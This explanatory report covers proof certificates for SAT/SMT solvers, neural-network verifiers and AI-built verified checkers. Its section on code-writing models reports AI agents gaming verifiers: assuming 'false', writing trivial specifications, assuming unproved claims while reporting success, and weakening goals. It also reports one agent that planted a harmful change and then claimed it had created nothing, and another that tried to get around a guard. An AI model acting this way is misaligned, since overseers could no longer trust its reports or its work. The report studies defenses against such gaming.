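Sledgehammer, SMTCoq, lean-smt and `bv_decide` all end with a theorem about the user's original goal, so a faulty translation cannot produce a false theorem. A certificate checked outside a proof assistant does not protect against translation errors. When cake_lpr accepts a proof, for example, it establishes that the clauses in one file have no solution, but not that they correctly describe the original problem.

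In the earlier problem of coloring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue, the input needs two clauses for 3² + 4² = 5², one requiring at least one of 3, 4 and 5 to be red and another requiring at least one to be blue. If the program that writes the clauses mistakenly adds a pair for 3, 4 and 6 as well, the extra clauses could rule out a valid coloring. The solver could then produce a correct proof that no coloring satisfies the file.

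Mathematicians can close this gap by proving the translation correct. Tan and colleagues note that a team did so in Rocq for the coloring problem. *PBLean* gives a second example. Marijn Heule and Manfred Scheucher used a SAT solver to prove that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Another team later formalized the translation in Lean.

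A program may also misread the right file. Philipp found that drat-trim interpreted numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it read "−010" as −8. It therefore reported a contradiction between the clauses "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false" when the second was written as "−010". The SMT solver Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. It produced a valid proof that all the assumptions together were contradictory, and a verified LRAT checker accepted that proof, but the input had already withdrawn one of the assumptions.

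The checker must read the original input instead of relying on the solver's version, as Philipp's checkers for Z3's answers do. The code that reads the input then becomes part of the trusted base. For cake_lpr, Tan and colleagues proved that printing a formula and reading it back returns the same formula. That rules out many errors, but the property would still hold if the printer and reader both implemented the file format incorrectly in the same way.

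## How can a claim about a neural network be checked independently?

A program that verifies neural networks can attach a certificate to each answer, and a much simpler program can then check the certificate. The certificate for an "unsafe" answer is a single input for which the network produces an unsafe output. The certificate for a "safe" answer has to cover every allowed input and can contain hundreds of thousands of lists of numbers.

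A verifier searches a given range of inputs for one that leads to a bad output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. If it reports that the network is "safe" because no such input exists, this check isn't available, and the report may be wrong because of a bug or the rounding errors that also affect the verifier *Reluplex*. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a verifier that produces evidence for its "safe" answers as well.

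### Splitting a network into linear cases

Most of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs f = max(z, 0). If z is positive, the unit is active and f = z. Otherwise it is inactive and f = 0. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard algorithms can decide whether they have a solution within given bounds.

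A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Each ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so a verifier cannot try them all. Instead it starts by ignoring the connection between z and f in every unit and solving the linear equations that remain. There are three possible results:

- The equations have no solution. The full problem then has none either, because it only adds requirements.
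- The equations have a solution that also happens to satisfy every ReLU. This is a genuine counterexample.
- The equations have a solution that violates some ReLU. The verifier then splits the problem in two. In one half that unit is active, so z ≥ 0 and f = z. In the other it is inactive, so z ≤ 0 and f = 0.

The verifier treats each half the same way. If the network is safe, the search ends with a tree in which every leaf is a linear problem with no solution.

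### The Farkas lemma

The certificate for a leaf relies on the Farkas lemma, a result about linear equations and inequalities. Write the equations as A·v = 0, where v lists the variables, and suppose each variable vᵢ must lie between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ. According to the lemma, exactly one of the following is true:

- Some v within the bounds satisfies all the equations.
- There is a list of multipliers, one for each equation, such that multiplying the equations by them and adding the results gives a left side that is negative for every v within the bounds.

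Any solution would make the left side of the combined equation 0. If the left side is always negative, no solution exists.

To check a list of multipliers, a program adds up the equations and finds the coefficient cᵢ of each variable. The left side is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. The program therefore accepts the certificate if

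Σ cᵢuᵢ (over positive cᵢ) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over negative cᵢ) < 0.

This takes only multiplication and addition. The checker also needs only the easier half of the lemma, that such multipliers rule out a solution. The harder half guarantees that multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. If that half were wrong, a verifier might fail to find a certificate, but the checker would not accept a false one.

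### A network with two neurons

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

- z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(z₁)
- z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and f₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- y = 2f₂ − f₁

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Desmartin and colleagues ask whether y can lie between 4 and 5. Showing that y cannot reach 1.5 is harder.

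From the input ranges, z₂ is at most 1, so f₂ is also at most 1, and f₁ is at least 0. If the verifier ignores the ReLUs, it can choose f₂ = 1 and f₁ = 0, which gives y = 2. But f₂ can be 1 only if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then f₁ is 1 instead of 0. The verifier has to split. The available equations are:

```
(1)  2·x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
(2)  x2 − x1 − z2 = 0
(3)  2·f2 − f1 − y = 0
(4)  f2 − z2 = 0          only if unit 2 is active
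(5)  f1 − z1 = 0          only if unit 1 is active
```

The proof tree has three leaves, each with its own multipliers:

| Case | Multipliers | Combined equation | Largest left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 inactive | 1 for (3) | 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 | −1.5 |
| Unit 2 active, unit 1 inactive | −2, 2, 1, −2 for (1) to (4) | −6x₁ − f₁ − y + 2z₁ = 0 | −1.5 |
| Both active | −1, 2, 1, −2, 1 for (1) to (5) | x₂ − 4x₁ − y = 0 | −0.5 |

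When both units are active, x₂ is at most 1, −4x₁ is at most 0, and −y is at most −1.5 because y is at least 1.5 by assumption. The left side is therefore at most −0.5, but the equation requires it to be 0. When unit 2 is inactive, f₂ is 0, so the left side is at most 0 − 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. In the remaining case, unit 1 is inactive, so z₁ is at most 0 and the term 2z₁ cannot increase the left side.

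The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover every possibility, by checking that each split has one branch where a unit is active and another where the same unit is inactive. Without this check, a faulty verifier could omit a branch that contains a counterexample.

The true maximum of y is 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Suppose a faulty verifier claimed that y never reaches 0.9. When both units are active, the multipliers in the table now allow the left side to be as large as 1 − 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the checker rejects them. No other multipliers would work in that case, because the constraints have a solution.

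A good verifier would have computed that z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so f₁ = z₁ always holds and only unit 2 needs a split. Verifiers constantly search for such shortcuts, because each unit settled in advance can halve the size of the tree. Such a shortcut is called a bound-tightening lemma, and it needs its own evidence. Here the evidence would be multipliers showing that z₁ ≥ 0, plus a rule that a unit with z ≥ 0 is active. The checker has a short list of such rules because the Farkas lemma covers only linear steps.

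### Marabou's proof trees

Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou, an established verifier. According to their paper, no other neural-network verifier at the time could produce proofs of its "safe" answers. Marabou solves linear problems by repeatedly adding multiples of some equations to others. The modified version records which multiples of the original equations went into each new one. When no values within the bounds can satisfy an equation, the multiples recorded for it are the multipliers for the leaf.

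Marabou may tighten bounds thousands of times while solving one linear problem, and many of those bounds aren't used in the final contradiction, so storing a proof for each would waste memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and another for its lower bound, and update each list when its bound improves. Each list shows how to derive its bound directly from the bounds at the start of that branch, so the storage for these bounds doesn't grow with the number of steps. Lemmas that depend on a ReLU are stored separately.

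Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou returned "safe" for 113 of the 180 queries. The proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected the certificates for 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000, probably because of rounding. These leaves came from 16 of the 113 queries, and one query accounted for a large share.

Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 failed leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic. It reported that none had a solution, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers were right even where its certificates were wrong. But anyone who relies on those 16 answers must also trust cvc5, unless it supplies its own proofs. Isac and colleagues suggest inserting such proofs into the tree.

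Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7 percent on average, and checking them usually took much less time than the original search. The team had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7 percent may not include the resulting slowdown. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof. As with SMT solvers, a mistake in this preprocessing could produce a valid certificate for the wrong problem.

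### A checker with a proved core

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of error as the verifier. For instance, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ − 0.5 equals 0.5, but double precision gives −0.5 because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶. If a leaf's sum contained such numbers, the checker could report a contradiction that doesn't exist. The example is extreme, but a safety argument shouldn't depend on such numbers never occurring.

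Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. It calculates with exact numbers, and the program they reason about is the program they run. They proved several things about it:

- If the checker accepts the multipliers for a leaf, the leaf's linear problem has no solution.
- Each ReLU split covers every possible solution.
- Each of the eight rules for bound-tightening lemmas is valid. Imandra found all these proofs automatically.

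The theorems proved so far cover separate parts of the checker. They do not show that if the checker accepts a whole proof tree, the original query has no solution. For example, the checker has to carry the right bounds from each branch to the next, and a mistake there might not contradict any of these theorems. Even a complete proof would leave Imandra in the trusted base, since it both checks the theorems and runs the checker.

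Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 safe queries about a robot that finds its way without a map. Both accepted every proof. The C++ checker averaged about 0.05 seconds per proof and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Exact arithmetic accounts for some of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of it to data structures they chose to make the program easier to reason about, so a faster version may be possible.

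The comparison is discouraging for now because the networks in this robot benchmark are tiny, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. At the same ratio, a proof that takes the C++ checker one minute would take the Imandra checker about a day and a half.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes that verifiers export their multipliers as exact fractions. The verifier can still search in floating-point arithmetic, because only the final certificate has to be exact. In this version every constraint is an inequality, and the constraints together have the form A·v ≤ b. A certificate is a list of multipliers w, none of them negative, for which

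wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0 ≤ wᵀb, which is false. The condition wᵀA = 0 requires every variable to cancel exactly, so a checker that rounds could not confirm it reliably.

Gokavarapu also proves that when a problem in d variables has no solution, there is always a certificate that uses at most d + 1 of the inequalities. A verifier may have collected far more, so it can leave most of them out of the certificate. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) extends the idea to the design of a whole verifier, which would attach a certificate every time it discards a region of inputs or learns a new inequality. The paper also outlines experiments to test this design.

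### Smaller proofs

Proof size was the next obstacle. In later experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, the average proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Many justified lemmas that the verifier had recorded in case they were useful later. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the unnecessary ones in two steps.

In the first step, the program traces what each leaf depends on. A leaf's combined equation uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. The program finds every lemma the leaf needs by looking up the lemmas that produced those bounds, then the lemmas those relied on, and so on.

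The second step removes lemmas that a leaf doesn't need. A leaf's left side only has to be negative, and it is often well below zero, which leaves some slack. In one of the paper's examples, the left side is at most −2. One lemma lowered the upper bound of a variable with coefficient 1 from 1 to 0. Without that lemma, the left side would be at most −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be dropped. The program starts with the lemmas that contribute least and stops when the slack runs out. A variant considers the whole tree and starts with lemmas that themselves rely on many others.

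None of this code has to be trusted, because the checker would reject any leaf that had lost a lemma it needed.

Across six sets of benchmarks, the best version made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It added 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time on most of the sets. On the ACAS Xu networks, the average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8.

Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more queries. Of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, run with 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit, the original version returned "safe" for 82 and ran out of memory on 57. With the first step alone, the verifier returned "safe" for 107 and never ran out of memory, although it ran out of time on 29. The versions that also exploited slack produced smaller proofs but returned "safe" for only 104 and 96 queries.

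Isac and colleagues plan to make the C++ checker check the proofs of bound-tightening lemmas, as the Imandra checker already does. The C++ checker may therefore have accepted some lemmas without checking their proofs. If so, a full check would take longer than these times indicate.

Another way to get a smaller proof is to verify a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that merges neurons with similar outputs. Suppose three neurons in one layer always output 0, 0 and a number between 0.09 and 0.11, and the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The method deletes all three and adds an unknown number from that range to the next neuron's sum. For any input, the smaller network allows the original's output and some others.

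The certificate then has two parts. One shows that the smaller network is safe, and Marabou can already produce it. The other shows that the smaller network allows every output the original can produce, so its safety carries over to the original. A program can check this second part just by repeating the interval arithmetic for each merged group. If merging allows too many extra outputs, the smaller network may appear unsafe when the original is not, and the method must then restore some of the detail. Elboher and colleagues describe the approach as work in progress and have yet to implement and test it.

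### Certificates from bound propagation

Many verifiers for larger networks use bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The simplest form treats each neuron separately. In the toy network, f₂ lies between 0 and 1 and f₁ between 0 and 3, so y lies between −3 and 2. This range doesn't rule out 1.5, because the method doesn't account for f₁ and f₂ depending on the same inputs.

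The CROWN family of verifiers keeps track of this by bounding each uncertain ReLU with straight lines. Unit 2 has z₂ between −1 and 1. On that range, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two endpoints, so f₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Unit 1 is always active, so f₁ = z₁. Substituting both gives

y ≤ (z₂ + 1) − z₁ = (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

This proves that y cannot reach 1.5, and in this case the bound is the exact maximum, found without splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true graph accumulate, so the bounds become looser and verifiers often have to split.

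The certificate for such a calculation consists of the range and the lines for each neuron. A checker only has to test an upper line at the two ends of the range, because the graph of a ReLU never bends downward. The lower bound f ≥ αz holds for every α between 0 and 1. A verifier can therefore spend hours tuning α to get the best result, and the checker only has to confirm that the chosen value is between 0 and 1.

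*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such certificates in Lean. An outside verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, supplies the ranges, the lines, the values of α and any assumptions about which units are active. TorchLean recalculates the bounds from one neuron to the next and accepts the certificate only if they match the bounds it contains.

TorchLean also tries to ensure that the network someone verifies is the same one that runs. Developers usually write a network in PyTorch, a machine learning library, then export it to another format for the verifier, and each conversion can change what the network computes. TorchLean uses a single Lean definition to train, run and verify the network. The proofs do not cover the fast code for graphics processors, and George and colleagues list its agreement with the Lean definition as an assumption.

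They tried the system on 30 queries about small networks that recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection:

| Method | Safe answers out of 30 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ranges, in Lean | 0 | 6.1 seconds |
| Straight-line bounds, in Lean | 6 | 22.6 seconds |
| Straight-line bounds with tuned α, in Lean | 6 | 14.2 seconds |
| Outside verifier, unchecked | 13 | about 8 seconds |

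More than half of what the outside verifier could establish therefore had no confirmation from Lean. Even the six confirmed answers depend on more than Lean's logic. A Python program converted each network and property into a format that Lean could read, and an error in that conversion could mean that Lean checked the wrong network or property. For speed, the recalculation used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic Lean's kernel cannot check, so the answers also depend on the compiled program and the processor.

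George and colleagues have written an exact model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean that could remove part of this dependence, but the model is slow. In one experiment, a program searched for weaknesses in a neural controller and adjusted the controller accordingly. This took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model, about 80,000 times as long.

The checker is fast when the network is simple. For a digit classifier with no hidden layers, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 test images, taking an average of 0.032 milliseconds for each. The certificate for an image shows that changing any of its 64 pixels by up to 0.02 cannot change the classifier's answer. The classifier labeled 349 of the images correctly, so 31 correct answers had no certificate.

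### Size, arithmetic and scope

Better engineering will make certificates smaller, but there is probably a limit. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a bad input is NP-complete, so "unsafe" answers have short certificates, but finding them can be very hard. If every "safe" answer also had a certificate whose length grew only polynomially with the network, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal. Most experts expect that they are not, but nobody has proved it. If the experts are right, some safe networks have no short certificate in any format, though these may not include the networks people want to verify.

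In practice, size already severely limits this kind of checking. For their 2025 experiments, Isac and colleagues used every benchmark from the annual neural-network verification competition on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well. The largest network had 1,750 neurons, in seven layers of 250. Even with the smaller proofs, more than a third of the 189 queries about it timed out after five hours. Today's language models have billions of weights and use non-ReLU operations, for which this proof format has no rules.

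Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't account for rounding in the network. Marabou's certificates concern an ideal network that calculates with real numbers, while a network on a chip rounds after almost every operation. George and colleagues cite work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who exploited rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's guarantees. If the proof shows that an output stays well outside the forbidden range, a separate bound on the rounding error may be enough to extend the guarantee to the network on the chip. Rounding might push an output that is only just outside the range into it.

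The properties checked are also narrow. In most of these experiments, the verifier takes a range for each input and checks whether the outputs can satisfy some linear inequalities. For an image classifier, a certificate typically shows that small changes to one particular picture cannot change its label, so each new picture needs a new certificate. The benchmark closest to language contains two classifiers that receive a sentence as a list of 30 numbers and have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its certificates cover ranges of those numbers around chosen sentences, and someone still has to judge whether the ranges include every rewording that matters.

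## Can AI agents build the checkers without being trusted themselves?

AI agents can write a proof checker without being trusted, provided that a program they cannot influence checks their proofs and people review the specifications. The most thorough test of this idea is *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, published in November 2026. In it, Philipp had AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code for a set of checkers, while humans reviewed only the specifications.

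### How code-writing models game a verifier

Many earlier projects use Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. A programmer adds a specification and some hints to the code, and Verus turns them into queries for the SMT solver Z3. For each query, Z3 checks, in effect, whether part of the program can violate its specification. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, Verus accepts the program.

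Verus also lets users assume a fact without proving it, which helps them debug proofs. But anything follows from a falsehood, so a program that assumes "false" always passes verification.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, had a language model translate verified programs into Verus and reused its successful translations as examples in later rounds. When they removed their filters against cheating, the model assumed "false" in one program, and soon in all of them. After they blocked this, it used trivial specifications and a rarely used setting that permits infinite loops. The full system therefore has a model try to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list, and discards the specification if that program passes.

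*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave a model finished code with a specification and asked only for the proof. The system proved 137 of 150 tasks. Its filter strips the proof from each candidate, checks that the remaining code and specification match the originals, and searches for added assumptions. The filter rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates, or 12.4 percent. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a similar filter that rejects any assumption that was not in the original task.

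Instructions are a weaker defense than filters. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes agents writing security software in SPARK, another language for verified programs. One agent could not prove some claims, so it assumed them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places. Banning all exclusions was impractical because some code, such as networking code, has to be excluded.

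A high acceptance rate can mean little even when no model cheats. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced a published method for generating programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for a standard set of coding problems. But the method never asked for conditions that the result had to meet, and 94.7 percent of the accepted programs stated none. Dafny had proved that those programs would finish without certain errors, but not that their answers were right.

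Filters like these also leave the solver in the trusted base. If Z3 wrongly answers "unsatisfiable", the program passes.

### One specification, two checkers

Philipp used Claude models, mostly Opus 5.5. For each kind of certificate, the work follows the same steps:

1. A person decides what to build. Agents write a specification in Isabelle that defines the problem and the steps a certificate may contain. They also write a checker and prove that whatever it accepts is true. Isabelle's kernel checks the proof, and its code generator turns the checker into a program, the reference checker.
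2. The person reviews whether the specification says what was meant, while other agents look for counterexamples. Each counterexample becomes a test that the checker must reject.
3. The system freezes the specification by refusing any attempt by the implementing agents to change it. An agent that finds it unworkable can report the problem with evidence, but cannot fix it.
4. Different agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus. Verus cannot read Isabelle, so they first copy the specification line by line into Verus's language.
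5. A separate agent rebuilds everything from a clean state and repeats the tests, because an agent's evidence about its own work does not count.

When both checkers run, a false certificate gets through only if two programs, proved correct with different tools, both wrongly accept it. The programs are not fully independent, since the agents that wrote the Rust versions could read the Isabelle theories. Reviews and tests support the claim that the Verus copy of each specification matches the original, but there is no proof. Only the Isabelle checker covers fixed-width binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic.

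Each result also comes with a trust manifest, which lists the assumptions, parsers, output code and unchecked tools that the result relies on, with a reason for each. A program searches the code for assumptions and similar shortcuts, and fails if the manifest omits any that it finds or lists any that it doesn't find. No outside party signs the manifests yet, so a recipient cannot confirm that a manifest belongs to a particular program.

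### Certifying the solver behind the Rust checkers

The Rust checkers were meant to remove the need to trust solvers like Z3, but their own proofs depended on Z3. The agents therefore modified Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. Some steps in the certificate have hints like those in LRAT, and others need evidence from a theory, such as Farkas multipliers for arithmetic. Where Z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a "hole", which always fails its check. The checkers trace back from the final contradiction and require only the steps it depends on to pass, so a hole elsewhere does not make them reject the certificate.

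The agents then ran Verus on the Rust checkers again and passed each certificate to both SMT checkers. One of the two is among the Rust programs being verified, so if it were faulty, it could approve a bad certificate for its own proof. The reference checker should still reject that certificate, because it does not depend on Verus.

A certificate shows that a query has no solution, but not that Verus generated the right query from the Rust code. Verus translates Rust into queries in several stages. A validator exported from Isabelle checks the last stage by recomputing the query from Verus's log and comparing it with the text that Z3 received. The earlier stages, called the front end, must still be trusted.

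Philipp tested this on 20 Rust packages. Verus produced 3,726 queries, and the system certified and validated every one. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the Isabelle checker for binary numbers accepted the other 16.

| Package | Queries | Verification by Verus | Certification and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 seconds | 545 seconds |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 seconds | 743 seconds |
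| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 17 example packages | 193 | 21 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 seconds | 1,345 seconds |

The totals are similar mainly because Verus was slow on the SMT checker. For the answer-set checker, certification took seven times as long as the original verification.

### Answer sets and solver bugs

Answer-set programming describes a search problem as a list of rules. For example, the rules "choose a unless b is chosen" and "choose b unless a is chosen" have two answer sets, one containing only a and the other only b. Researchers have used it to look for attacks on security protocols. If no answer set exists, there is no attack within the limits of the model, so a solver that wrongly reports no answer set could hide a real attack.

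The agents modified the solver clingo to produce certificates. In 15,693 runs with options that the format supports, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. In 6,832 of the runs, the solver had found an answer set, which is easy to check without a certificate. In the rest, it reported that no answer set existed or that the one it had found was the best possible.

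The Rust checker for LRAT was as fast as the fastest unverified checker on a single thread, and about eight times as fast as cake_lpr. But unlike cake_lpr, it relies on an unverified compiler.

Philipp's tests found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One test required Z3 to find a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. Z3 reported that no solution existed, although {0, 1, 2, 3} is one. Clasp, the search engine inside clingo, sometimes reported a wrong optimum. Neither defect affected the certified results, because Verus does not use Z3's finite sets and the checkers reject bad certificates.

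As described earlier, Sundance gave a valid proof of the wrong problem. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) designed the solver to be simpler and more trustworthy than existing ones. It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3, and writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer. The proof records the clauses that Sundance's components send to a SAT solver, so it cannot reveal an earlier mistake in reading the input.

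Philipp's example opens a temporary section, assumes x = 1, closes the section and then assumes x = 2. Closing the section withdraws the first assumption, so x = 2 is a solution. But Sundance proved only that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's SMT checkers certify an answer only if every assumption behind it is still in force.

### What the agents' own tests missed

The validator for Verus's queries relies on a formal description of Verus's intermediate language. Six independent reviews examined this description, and four of them found holes, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth, a reviewer built a complete example in which the system certified and validated a false result because two trusted programs had read the same text differently. The agents then made both programs follow the same rules and compared them on two million generated inputs without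 finding another disagreement.

Another review tested the parser for binary and floating-point numbers by planting 18 errors in it. The agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of those could have made the checker accept a false claim, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18.

Philipp also wanted a red-team test in which AI agents would try to deceive the system's final check, but the agents' safety guardrails blocked or halted the attempt. One agent planted a harmful change before stopping, then wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp's team of agents used a fixed list of planted defects instead.

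The verified LRAT checker rejected all five false proofs, and the validator stopped all 39 attacks on the translation, but the tools that enforce the process accepted 14 of 17 planted defects. Philipp traced these failures to six gaps. In three, a guard blocked only some of the ways to do what it was meant to prevent, and in the other three there was no guard. After repairs, the system stopped every planted defect, but the agents had written the repairs for those defects, so the result is weak evidence about how the system would handle new attacks.

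The same agents wrote the checkers and the process tools, so the difference in results is some evidence that the proofs helped, although the process tools had also been tested less.

### What stayed trusted

The project removed Z3 from the trusted base for every certified query, along with the agents' tests and reports. The following remained:

- Isabelle's kernel and code generator;
- the compilers for Standard ML and Rust;
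- Verus's front end and standard library;
- the parsers that read the input and the code that prints the verdict;
- the specifications and their Verus copies;
- the tools that protect specifications and check manifests.

The front end is a known weak point. Philipp lists three bugs in the version of Verus used that let it accept a false claim. Verus sends Z3 the wrong query, Z3 correctly answers "unsatisfiable", and the certificate is valid even though the claim is false. The Isabelle checkers protect the project's certificates from these bugs, but they would not protect someone else's Rust program verified with Verus.

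The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. People have to review 2,546 lines of specifications and 2,538 lines of their Verus copies, about 4 percent of the total. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division of labor and estimates that it would save more than 90 percent of human review, which is consistent with this figure. But Philipp's trusted base also includes about 8,500 lines of parsers, drivers and output code that no person has read.

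One author gathered the evidence on one laptop, and the code was not a neutral sample. Of the 17 example packages, nine came from Philipp's own tutorial, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before anyone designed the certificate format. Philipp therefore makes no claim about how much of other people's code the system could certify.

All the agents also came from one model family, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Using different kernels and solvers limits this risk for proofs, but not for specifications or unverified parsers.

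The guards also run under the agents' own account, so a determined agent could disable them. One agent doing a legitimate cleanup tried to get around a guard, and a separate permission system stopped it. Philipp leaves moving the guards out of the agents' reach to future work. Anyone can recheck the finished proofs and certificates without trusting the process that produced them, but a human still has to read the specifications.

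### The SymCrypt proofs

Microsoft uses Lean rather than an SMT-based verifier for most of its verification work on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes how two programs, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean. People and agents write a Lean specification that follows the published standard, line by line where possible. Agents then prove that the translated code meets the specification, and Lean checks the proofs.

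The project covers about 16,700 lines of Rust with 237,000 lines of Lean, of which 2,827 are the core specifications. While working on proofs, agents cannot edit specifications, axioms or Rust code without a person's approval. Ho and colleagues still found that models tried to cheat by using unsound assumptions or weakening goals, so people have to read the theorem statements carefully.

One proof attempt exposed a bug in an implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. A function should return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. It computes a number d that has a 1 in every binary position where any pair differs, subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 binary digits and keeps the last 8. If the lists differ so that d = 65,281, then d − 1 is 65,280, and the shift gives 255, which means "equal". The correct shift is 16 digits, which gives 0.

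An agent that could not finish a proof about SymCrypt's SHA-3 code drafted a bug report and a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had independently found the same bug by testing. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test versions of Windows now use the verified code for SHA-3 and for ML-KEM, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. Automatically generated web pages show developers what each theorem guarantees and which assumptions remain, much like a trust manifest.

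Lean's kernel does not check everything, because some proofs use native evaluation or `bv_decide`. Ho and colleagues also trust Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler, and hand-written descriptions of some library functions and processor instructions. They do not prove that the code is free of timing leaks.

| Project | What decides whether a proof counts | Main guard against gaming | Trusted translation from Rust |
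|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | Verus and Z3 | Rules and other AI models | All of Verus |
| AutoVerus | Verus and Z3 | Comparison with the original code and specification | All of Verus |
| SymCrypt | Lean's kernel, plus compiled code for two tactics | Restricted editing and human review of theorem statements | Charon and Aeneas |
| Philipp's checkers | Isabelle's kernel, and Verus with certified solver answers | Frozen specifications and trust manifests | Verus's front end |

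## Can the compiler and the hardware be taken out of the trusted base?

Engineers can take the compiler out of the trusted base, and for small systems they have also proved that a processor's design runs the software correctly. Such a proof can only cover a description of the chip, not the physical chip. No such proof covers the accelerators that run large AI models, so one proposal is to have small trusted devices recheck samples of their computations.

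A proof about source code shows what the program does according to a formal definition of its language, but the processor runs the bytes that a compiler, an assembler and a linker produce from that source. Suppose a programmer proves that a function overwrites a secret key with zeros before it returns. If nothing reads those zeros later, an optimizing compiler may delete the instructions that write them. The key then stays in memory, even though the proof is still correct about the source.

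Bergeron and Gorna (2026) present a way to run firmware logic proved in Rocq on small microcontrollers. Their tools translate the logic into Scheme, compile it to bytecode and run it on a virtual machine. The proof covers only the logic, so the compiler and the virtual machine stay in the trusted base.

### Proving the compiler correct once

CompCert's developers, led by Xavier Leroy, split their compiler into passes that each translate one intermediate language into the next. For each pass, they proved that the new program behaves like the old one. Such a proof relates the states of the two programs, for example by requiring that register 3 always holds the value of the variable x. It then shows that whenever the old program takes a step, such as adding 1 to x, the new program can take steps that restore the relation. Chaining these proofs covers the whole series of passes for every program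 compiled.

"Behavior" here means inputs, outputs and whether the program finishes. It does not include the contents of memory, so even a verified compiler may leave the secret key there.

For some compiler passes, checking each result is easier than proving the pass correct. CompCert uses unverified code to decide which variables to keep in registers. A verified checker then examines each result, and compilation stops if the check fails.

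CompCert's theorem is about the compiler as defined in Rocq, but the version people run has been translated into OCaml and compiled. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) points out that CompCert has no proof down to its own machine code. CakeML has such a proof because its developers run the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produces the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the machine code does what the compiler's definition requires. Candle's proof builds on that theorem.

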